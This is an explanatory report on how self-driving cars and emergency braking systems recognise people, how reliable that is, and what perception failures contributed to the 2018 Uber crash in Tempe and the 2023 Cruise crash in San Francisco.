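# How self-driving cars tell people from other objects, and how reliably

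## How does a car decide that something is a person?

A self-driving car has to work out, many times a second, what is around it and where each thing is heading. Its software turns readings from cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "car" or "pedestrian". Many ordinary cars do a more limited version of this for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent. In this report, "person" means any human on or near the road outside a vehicle, including cyclists, wheelchair users and someone lying on the tarmac. The report uses "pedestrian" where a source or a rule uses that word.

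Engineers usually build the software as a series of stages. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Technical University of Munich, divides it into sensing, perception, planning and control. It divides perception further into detection (what is there, and where), tracking (linking the detections of one object over time) and prediction (where the object will go next). Each stage works on the output of the one before, so a detection error affects every later stage. The stages also run at different rates. In a small-drone example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), detection runs about 30 times a second and the planner about 10. Some newer driving systems compute steering and braking directly from sensor data, without explicitly labelling objects first. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026)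 describes this approach as increasingly common.

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres every second, and under firm braking on a dry road it needs roughly 14 metres to stop. That leaves a little under two seconds for the car to recognise her and start braking.

### What the sensors pick up

A camera records a pedestrian's outline, posture and clothing, which are the best evidence that she is a person and not a post of the same height. It does not measure distance directly. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists poor light, glare, dirt and motion blur among the things that degrade camera images.

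Lidar returns a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. In that cloud she is an upright shape of a certain height and width, separate from the parked van behind her. The distances also help the car recognise flat images. Waymo (2021), describing its own driverless system, gives the example of a camera detecting a stop sign that lidar helps to identify as a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. A life-size picture of a person on a bus poses the same problem. Rain, fog and snow weaken lidar, and its range varies considerably between models. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) gives 100 to 120 metres for two commercial models, while Waymo gave up to 300 metres for its own.

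Radar sends out radio waves and measures how far away a reflecting surface is and how fast it is approaching or receding. It gets the speed from the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of an echo from something that moves. The speed is *v* = *λf*/2, where *λ* is the radar's wavelength and *f* is the frequency shift. A common car radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres, so a person walking straight towards a stationary radar at 1.4 metres a second shifts the echo by about 720 hertz. Radar measures this movement directly, whereas camera and lidar systems generally have to infer it by comparing successive images or scans. Radar also works better in darkness and bad weather.

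Radar can also pick out a walking person by the movement of their limbs. Swinging arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso and add small Doppler shifts around the main one. *Application of Deep Learning on Millimeter-Wave Radar Signals* calls this pattern micro-Doppler. A post has no such pattern, and the body of a car moves as one piece. Animals are harder to tell from people because their legs swing too. In *Pedestrian and Animal Recognition Using Doppler Radar Signature and Deep Learning*, Buchman, Drozdov and colleagues (2022) trained a network to separate the two and reached an AUC of 0.95 on a public test set and just over 0.85 on a private one. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) Their data came from a radar recognition contest, not from trials on a moving car, where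 the task is harder.

The task is harder because the radar itself is moving. To a radar travelling at 50 km/h, every lamp post and parked van has a Doppler shift, and the software must work out which shifts come from the car's own motion. Fang and colleagues built their system around this step. It estimates the car's motion, predicts the shift that stationary objects should show, and suppresses echoes that match. The woman on the kerb is difficult for any such filter because radar measures only her speed along the line of sight, and she is walking across it, so her echo can look much like that of a post in the same spot. She also reflects radar more weakly than a car does, and the roadside framework lists pedestrians and cyclists among the objects that radar misclassifies.

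Cameras, lidar and radar each cover for some weakness in the others. Waymo (2026) argues for carrying all three because lidar and radar keep working when dirt or ice limits a camera's view.

### From readings to a label

The software that labels objects is nearly always a neural network, a program containing millions of adjustable numbers. To train it, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large collection of images or lidar scans and name each one. The network then processes an image or scan and produces its own boxes and names. A training procedure measures how far these are from the human marks and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network picks out most of the marked people without anyone having written rules about features such as heads and legs.

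Detection therefore depends heavily on how people are marked in the training data. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that networks learn whatever lies outside the marked boxes as background. If an annotator overlooks a person in the shadow of a doorway, that example trains the network slightly towards treating such a shape as background. The data also has to contain the kinds of people the car will meet. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer, says complete coverage is impossible in road traffic and suggests limiting what is claimed for the detector instead. Its example is a detector meant only for people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, three to fifty metres away and less than half hidden. The woman at 40 metres falls inside those limits, but she would fall outside them if the van hid two-thirds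 of her.

For each object, the network outputs a box, a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) explains that most detectors score each label independently, so the scores need not add up to 1, and that these detectors normally keep only the highest score. A woman pushing a pram might get 0.55 for "pedestrian" and 0.50 for "cyclist", and the rest of the car's software would receive only the "pedestrian" score.

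Engineers then set a threshold, and the system acts only on detections that score above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses (false negatives), in which the system fails to report a person who is there, but adds false alarms (false positives), in which it reports a person or obstacle that is not there. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is. Misclassification is a different error, in which the system finds the object but gives it the wrong label.

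### Why a score of 0.8 does not mean 80 per cent

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct. Neural networks are not calibrated by default. They are trained to give high scores to the marked objects in the training images, and a network that fits those images closely tends to be overconfident on new ones.

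*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the discrepancy in two detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar. It sorted each detector's detections in street scenes into 25 groups by score, then compared the average score in each group with the share that was correct. The average gap was 8.6 percentage points for the camera detector and 15.5 for the lidar one. On data artificially corrupted to imitate conditions such as fog and snow, the gaps grew to 13.0 and 22.5. Engineers can correct scores afterwards by fitting them to a separate set of marked examples. The best standard correction reduced the gaps to about 3 and 2 points on ordinary data, but only to about 7 on the corrupted data. These figures are averages over ten kinds of object, including people.

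A threshold tuned in one set of conditions therefore performs differently in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested this with an off-the-shelf camera detector. With a threshold chosen to limit misses to 20% of all road objects on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% at night.

Recalibration can't help when the network misses a person, because a missed person has no score to adjust. If the network draws no box around the woman, the software downstream gets the same output as it would for an empty stretch of road, without even a low score that might prompt caution.

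### Fusion, tracking and the decision to brake

When a car has more than one sensor, its software has to combine their data. Some systems merge the raw data before detection, while others run a detector on each sensor's data and merge the results. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) take the second approach. They collect the scores that each detector gives when a person is present and when none is, so they can calculate how much more often a new score occurs with a person than without. Suppose the camera's score is six times as common when a person is there, and the lidar's score is twice as common. Together, they multiply the odds of a person by 12. If the odds of a person being in that spot were 1 to 10 beforehand, they are now 12 to 10, and the system reports a person. With the camera's score alone, the odds would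 have been 6 to 10, and the system would not have reported one.

The multiplication is valid only if the sensors err independently of each other, given whether a person is there. Fog degrades camera and lidar together, so their errors are no longer independent. Venkatachalam and colleagues therefore add a small network that estimates local viewing conditions from the camera image and adjusts the weight of each sensor's evidence.

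A detection covers only one instant, so to learn that the woman is walking, and how fast, the tracker must match her box in this frame with her box in the last. Typically it predicts where each known object should be now, looks for a detection nearby, and corrects its estimate. Because detectors produce stray boxes, trackers often wait before confirming a new object. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) describes a tracker that confirms a track only when it is half a second old and has five matched detections, and deletes a confirmed track after half a second without a match. Settings differ between systems, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in half a second, which is a sizeable part of the distance our car has to spare.

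The prediction software then estimates where the pedestrian will go next. Simple methods assume she will keep her current speed and direction, so they work poorly for someone standing at the kerb, whose speed is zero until she steps out. The learned methods that now dominate also use the road layout and the movements of others. Finally, the planner compares her predicted path with the car's. If the two meet, the planner calls for the car to slow or brake, and the control software applies the brakes. Even if every earlier step is correct, the car can still hit her because it planned badly or braked late, which is a failure of driving rather than recognition.

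### Three ways to fail a person who is in view

The detector may never report her. That is a miss in the plain sense, and the later stages have nothing to work with.

The software can also detect a person but give her the wrong label. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian identified as a cyclist or a vehicle. The software still registers an object, so a car that avoids all solid objects may still stop for her. The wrong label causes harm mostly by making the car mispredict her movement. If the software labels her a vehicle and expects vehicles to keep to their lanes, it will forecast the wrong path when she crosses one.

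The tracker can also lose a person the detector has already found. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a case in which the obstacle is a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, nine frames last 0.3 seconds. In such a system, an isolated miss is harmless but a short run of misses can be fatal, so the share of frames in which a detector misses someone is a poor measure of danger unless we also know how often the misses come in a row.

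*GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) offers a rare count of failures at each stage, though its data come from fixed cameras that count people in crowds rather than from cameras on cars. Three trackers sharing one detector registered 98 to 99% of the people who crossed a virtual line in clear view, but only 39 to 47% of those who were more than three-quarters hidden. For a fourth system, which did better, the researchers traced the stage at which about 65 mostly hidden people were missed. In 20 cases, no nearby box could be matched to the person. In 23, there were boxes, but the track built from them showed no crossing. In 13, the system found the crossing but a later check rejected it. A better detector would have helped directly in the first 20 cases, and perhaps not at all in the last 13.

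### Driver assistance and driverless cars

This machinery is used in both driver assistance systems and driverless cars. A driver assistance system steers or brakes while a human remains responsible for driving. A driverless car does all the driving, and no human needs to take over. The engineering body SAE International publishes the usual scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, Level 3 requires a human to take over on request, and Levels 4 and 5 are driverless. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) does not count AEB as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. From Level 3 upwards, avoiding crashes is part of what the automated system must do.

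Results for one do not carry over to the other, mainly because of that difference in role. AEB backs up a human driver. If it misses the woman on the kerb, an attentive driver may still see her, and if it brakes for even half of the people whom drivers overlook, it saves lives. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a driverless car, which has no driver to notice the people it misses. A driverless car also has to act earlier, slowing down when somebody looks likely to step out, whereas AEB waits until a collision is imminent.

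The equipment also differs. Many AEB systems use only cameras and radar, while Waymo's driverless cars add several lidars and operate only within an operational design domain, the roads, speeds, light and weather for which the company has approved them. We can therefore infer little about a car with lidar from a poor AEB result in the dark, and we can't assume that a family hatchback's emergency braking is reliable because driverless taxis have a good record on mapped city streets.

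Investigators also find different faults in partial automation and in automated driving systems. According to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, the US crash investigators' summary of their cases, partial automation has considerable limits in detecting hazards, and drivers stop paying attention while it is on. In automated systems being tested on public roads, the investigators found weaknesses in detecting hazards and predicting how road users would move, and they found that safety drivers had grown complacent. Crash counts for the two are hard to compare because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the US road safety regulator's reporting rule, sets a lower severity threshold for reporting crashes involving automated systems than for those involving Level 2 assistance. Makers of privately owned cars may also never learn of a crash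 unless the owner tells them.

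## What went wrong in Tempe and San Francisco?

Detailed public records exist for two crashes in which a self-driving car hit a person. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi ran over a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. Each car had detected the woman seconds before hitting her.

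### Tempe: the last 5.6 seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own experimental driving system, which used a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, while an operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if something went wrong. At 9:58 pm the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the left, pushing her bicycle, where there was no crosswalk. She was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view.

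In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's output from that moment. The times below count back from the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
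| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path: emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

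NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, gives the first label as "vehicle" in its table but "other" in its narrative. The table is more reliable because it lists the radar and lidar detections separately. The lidar's first label, 0.4 seconds after the radar's, was "other," which may explain the discrepancy.

### Why the changing label mattered

Uber's system predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. The system normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

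The woman was walking across the road all this time. But each time the system changed her label, it was left with only her current position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the system also used the goal associated with that label, and predicted that this "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue up the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. An unbroken four-second record of her positions would have shown something moving steadily from left to right towards the car's lane.

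At 1.5 seconds she was partly in that lane, and the system again labelled her "other" and treated her as stationary. The planner generated a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

Uber's system never labelled the woman a pedestrian. That label would have helped, but less than one might expect, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that such a person would cross, it had to extrapolate from her movement, and it could do so only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared operators for it.

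### The second without braking

The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then began what Uber called "action suppression", holding back braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second, but the system didn't alert her when the suppression began.

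Uber told the investigators that it had added the one-second delay because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. Every automatic braking system faces some version of this trade-off. But even after the delay, if the hazard was still there, Uber's car braked up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

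In Tempe the one-second delay ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The alert then sounded, the operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed by about 4 mph since the emergency began, mostly or entirely because it was already slowing for a planned right turn.

By a rough calculation, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time, but would have slowed it to about 17 mph. The car was then doing 43 mph, or 19.2 m/s, and judging by its logged speeds, it was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which at 7 m/s² is about 26 metres. The car would therefore have reached the pedestrian at √(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 22.3), or about 7.5 m/s.

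This assumes full braking from the first instant, which the 5 m/s³ limit ruled out. Under that limit, deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car's speed after *t* seconds would have been 19.2 − 2.5*t*² m/s, so it would have covered the 22.3 metres in about 1.2 seconds, before braking fully, and hit her at about 34 mph.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact (calculated) | Speed on reaching her |
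|---|---|
| None for the emergency (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | about 34 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit) | about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once (what the tyres and road allowed) | stops about 2 metres short |

Removing action suppression alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 5 mph. The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered more. The last row shows the best result physically possible, which isn't realistic because a brake delay of a tenth of a second would have used up the 2 metres.

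The calculation also leaves out that a slower car would have arrived later, giving her more time to walk clear. Volvo's simulations of its factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) show how much this can matter. Uber switched the AEB off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with the AEB on. It braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact, and in 17 of the variations the car missed her because she had time to walk clear. In the other three, the AEB cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.

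Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it is weak evidence of whether the AEB would have recognised her at night. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. An ordinary driver assistance system might therefore have saved her, even though in Volvo's simulation it acted only 0.2 seconds before the moment when Uber's system registered an emergency.

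### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the limit on braking build-up from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's AEB could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but only at speeds up to 25 mph, which give the car more time to check a hazard before it must brake.

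Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted she would cross the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent it. This is evidence that the sensors had captured enough to identify her. It is weaker evidence that the new software would cope with a different person on a different road, because Uber tested it on the crash that had prompted several of the changes.

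### San Francisco: losing a person who was already tracked

The Cruise car, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside to supervise it, handled the early part of its encounter well. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash and published a redacted version of the analysis in a regulatory filing (Cruise, 2024). The car's lidar first detected the woman 38 seconds before the car hit her. The software labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her along the pavement, over one crosswalk and into another. She was crossing against the signal and had passed through the Cruise car's lane when she paused in the next one, in front of a Nissan with a human driver.

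The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Cruise's software had predicted paths for both her and the Nissan, and by then those paths were consistent with a collision between them. But the planner checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise car's. It did not account for the Nissan hitting her and throwing her somewhere else.

The Nissan carried her on its bonnet and roof for about 1.7 seconds, and within the first second the Cruise car's software began to label and track her only intermittently. According to notes on the filing published by Luu, a programmer, Exponent's timeline also shows that the software lost track of her 2 seconds before the Cruise car hit her and predicted a collision 0.41 seconds before impact. She landed face down in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, where the software detected something but could not track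 it accurately. At 0.25 seconds before impact, the software began braking and steering because the space ahead was occupied, but the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Exponent calculated that, to avoid her, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was just when she landed. It concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise went further in its blog post about the findings, writing that its car "unavoidably" struck her.

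The comparison with a human driver is plausible, since Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, but it is less convincing as a defence of the software. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the Cruise car could have braked to avoid her, and software can respond much faster than that. By Exponent's figures, a car designed to brake when it detected someone being thrown about in the next lane could have stopped in time. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also argues that the car had several possible ways to avoid its first impact with her. Exponent lists the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

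### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software inferred from the object's tracked position just before impact. The woman was lying so close in front of the car that the lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact, which it responded to by pulling over.

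The car stopped about 1.8 seconds after hitting her, stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, and moved off with her underneath. It reached 7.7 mph and travelled about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the manoeuvre was a safety feature, meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". It was unnecessary because the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to stop, but an error in its map had mislabelled the edge of that lane.

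The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a wide-angle camera on the car's left side throughout the dragging. Exponent found that the software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them. The software stopped the car immediately when it detected a supposed fault, one wheel turning at a different speed from the others. Luu adds that the wheel was spinning on her leg, that the software interpreted this as a failed speed sensor, and that the car could otherwise have gone as far as 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

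In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 copies of its software (NHTSA 2023, recall 23E-086). Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after some collisions when the car should stay where it is, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who is low on the ground in front of it. Cruise estimated that such a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles when the San Francisco crash happened. One crash can't refute the estimate, but it doesn't support the upper end of the range.

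Cruise said the car would have remained stationary with its software update. The update changed the subsystem that detects collisions and decides how the car responds. The recall report does not describe any improvement in tracking a person knocked down by another vehicle, or in recognising legs beside a wheel.

Most of this evidence came from Cruise, whose record calls for some caution. Exponent inspected the car and replayed its data, but it relied on material from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the material was complete. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the company later agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false record. Exponent's account of the dragging is still fairly credible because its findings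 count against Cruise, which paid for them.

### How far was recognition to blame?

In Tempe the system misclassified the woman throughout, and the investigators don't explain this satisfactorily. In one passage, the NTSB attributes it to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing where there was no crosswalk. That would explain a bad prediction for someone labelled "pedestrian", but not why the software labelled a woman on foot as a vehicle.

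A wrong label doesn't prove that recognition caused the crash. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses Tempe as its example. Even when engineers know that the predicted path was wrong, they can't tell from that alone whether the prediction software was faulty or had received bad labels. The paper suggests asking what would have happened if one part had worked correctly and the rest had stayed the same.

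For Tempe, that exercise suggests that either better recognition or better prediction might have been enough. The old prediction software could have extrapolated her walk across the road if the system had steadily labelled her a pedestrian. Even if the labels had kept changing, software that kept her earlier positions would have had a record of something approaching the car's lane. We can't tell from Uber's simulation which change mattered most, because the new version included all of them.

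The NTSB listed the operator first in its finding of probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and back up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators. Uber's design relied on a human to act in an emergency, although research has consistently found that people are poor at watching for rare failures in automation.

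San Francisco is weaker evidence that recognition fails in ordinary traffic, because the software identified the woman correctly until the Nissan hit her. It failed afterwards, when she tumbled over a car and then lay almost under the sensors, a situation that few training sets would contain. Exponent found that after a collision Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so the intermittent labelling did not contribute to the dragging. The dragging resulted partly from the software wrongly placing her at the side of the car, and with that error the car would have pulled over even if the software had labelled her correctly throughout.

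Cruise had remote staff who could connect to its cars, but they had no time to intervene because the car paused for less than a tenth of a second before moving off. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the car could have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian. The software already treated the woman as a pedestrian for this purpose, so such a rule could have prevented the dragging without any improvement in the detector.

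## Why are people hard to recognise in sensor data?

The woman hit in Tempe was hard for a detector to recognise because she was pushing a bicycle, and the woman hit in San Francisco because she ended up flat on the road with most of her body out of the sensors' view. Detectors also miss people for more common reasons, such as when they are far away, behind parked cars or on busy pavements. Researchers usually measure these effects by running detectors on recorded street scenes in which annotators have marked the people. The results are mostly for single images or scans, and tracking people over time can make up for some of the misses.

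### Distance

A person's height in a camera image is *h* = *fS*/*z* pixels, where *S* is their real height, *z* is their distance from the camera and *f* is its focal length in pixels. If *f* is 1,000, a woman 1.7 metres tall is 85 pixels high at 20 metres and about 43 at 40 metres. A one-metre child 50 metres away is only 20 pixels high, so the image holds almost no detail of limbs or clothing.

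People often appear small in driving images. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of driving images from thermal and ordinary cameras, takes 50 metres as the distance at which a car at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian to brake in time. In its own data and in an older thermal dataset, more than 35% of the labelled people were 29 pixels tall or less, which is roughly how tall an adult appears at that distance.

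*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) measured the effect on a detector that was strong for its time, using images from 31 European cities. The detector's miss rate was 8% for people taller than 40 pixels and 17% for people between 30 and 60 pixels, counting only those who were less than 40% hidden. (These are log-average miss rates, which average the miss rate over nine threshold settings, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image.)

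Lidar data are usually much sparser than camera images, and they get sparser with distance because the gaps between laser pulses widen both horizontally and vertically. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart in each direction, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide returns about 175 points at 20 metres, 44 at 40 metres and 11 at 80 metres. *Walking Further* (2026) reports that most existing lidar detectors perform poorly on the sparse data beyond 30 metres.

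Adding a camera to lidar helps, but people are still harder to detect at a distance. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, combined a lidar detector with a camera detector and tested them on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. Average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, was 90 for adults within 30 metres and 64 for those farther away. For bicycles, it fell from 81 to 27 over the same distances.

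### People partly hidden

When a parked car hides someone's legs, the network has to recognise the person from the parts still visible, mixed with part of the car. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, trained and tested a current camera detector on KITTI, a widely used set of German road scenes. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely hidden ones.

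Training a detector on more heavily hidden people helps it find them. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* compared two versions of the detector, one trained only on people who were up to 40% hidden and the other on people who were up to 80% hidden. On people between 40% and 80% hidden, the first version had a miss rate of 51% and the second 34%. The second version had a slightly higher miss rate for people in clearer view, 7.9% instead of 7.4%.

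Other remedies have done less well. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried three common ones: giving the detector estimated distances, blanking out parts of people during training, and adding network layers that give more weight to the visible parts. None improved detection on data from outside the training set. They then turned to the easier task of flagging people who are partly hidden, so that the car can allow for more uncertainty.

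Their method compares two estimates of a person's distance. The first is based on the height of the person's box, which detectors usually draw around the whole body even when part of it is hidden. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, taken from a network that estimates the distance of every pixel. The two roughly agree for a visible person. For one partly hidden pedestrian, the box height implied 20.8 metres, but the nearest surface was estimated at 13.6 metres because it belonged to something in front of the pedestrian. Ranking people by the difference between the two estimates separated heavily hidden people from fully visible ones with an AUC of 0.91. The method works only for people the detector has already found, so it does not help with the 27% that the detector missed.

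### Which parts are hidden, and how the person stands

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested how much a person's pose and which parts of their body are hidden affect recognition. They used 34,720 of the European street images, containing 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, such as the eyes, elbows and ankles, and recorded which were hidden. The researchers used these marks to work out whether the legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations also gave the direction each person faced.

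Researchers compared eight detectors. Five were designed to detect pedestrians. The other three were versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector, and one of these had extra training on pedestrian images. With the threshold at 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22% of people on average. Hiding a point on the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head.

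| Detector | Missed at threshold 0.25 | Missed at threshold 0.75 | Rise in miss rate when the left ankle is hidden (threshold 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 6% | 11% | 6 points |
| F2DNet | 11% | 40% | 12 points |
| YOLOv12-X | 19% | 51% | 33 points |
| YOLOv12-S | 20% | 62% | 33 points |
| YOLOv12-S, extra pedestrian training | 23% | 57% | 21 points |
| CSP | 25% | 52% | 17 points |
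| ALFNet | 34% | 61% | 29 points |
| MGAN | 42% | 47% | 32 points |

Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate at every threshold and the smallest differences between groups overall. But its lead over the other detectors is hard to interpret because the study did not count false alarms. A score of 0.25 can mean different things in different detectors, and a detector that tends to give higher scores will miss fewer people at any fixed threshold. The differences between groups within a single detector are better evidence than comparisons between detectors.

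The small effect of hiding the head may also be misleading, because the annotators counted a point as hidden even if the person's own body hid it. Someone walking away from the car therefore has hidden eyes and a hidden nose but a visible head. An obstacle covering the whole head may do much more harm. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* lists covered heads among the particularly difficult cases, explaining that street obstacles usually hide legs, which leaves few examples of hidden heads to learn from.

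Pose had a smaller effect than hidden legs. At the same threshold, the detectors missed people with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people with their legs apart, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. The side-view result is worrying because people crossing the road are usually seen from the side. All these differences were in the same direction among people taller than 110 pixels in the image, so distance does not explain them.

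The rarity of some poses does not explain all of the differences in detection either. Detectors did better on people with their legs apart, a pose that was more common in the images, but they did worse on people with straight arms, even though straight arms outnumbered bent ones three to one. This may be because someone standing with straight arms and closed legs has much the same outline as a post. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits an earlier finding. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) found that vertical structures were the background objects a detector most often mistook for people.

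### People sitting, bending or lying down

None of those pose categories covers a person on the ground. A standing person's box is typically about a third as wide as it is tall, while a box around someone lying across the road is about three times as wide as it is tall. Many detectors start with preset box shapes and learn to adjust those that overlap an object enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical minimum is 0.5. If an upright preset is centred on a lying person whose length equals its height, the IoU is only about 0.2. As *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* points out, a detector of this kind cannot learn or find an object that matches none of its presets.

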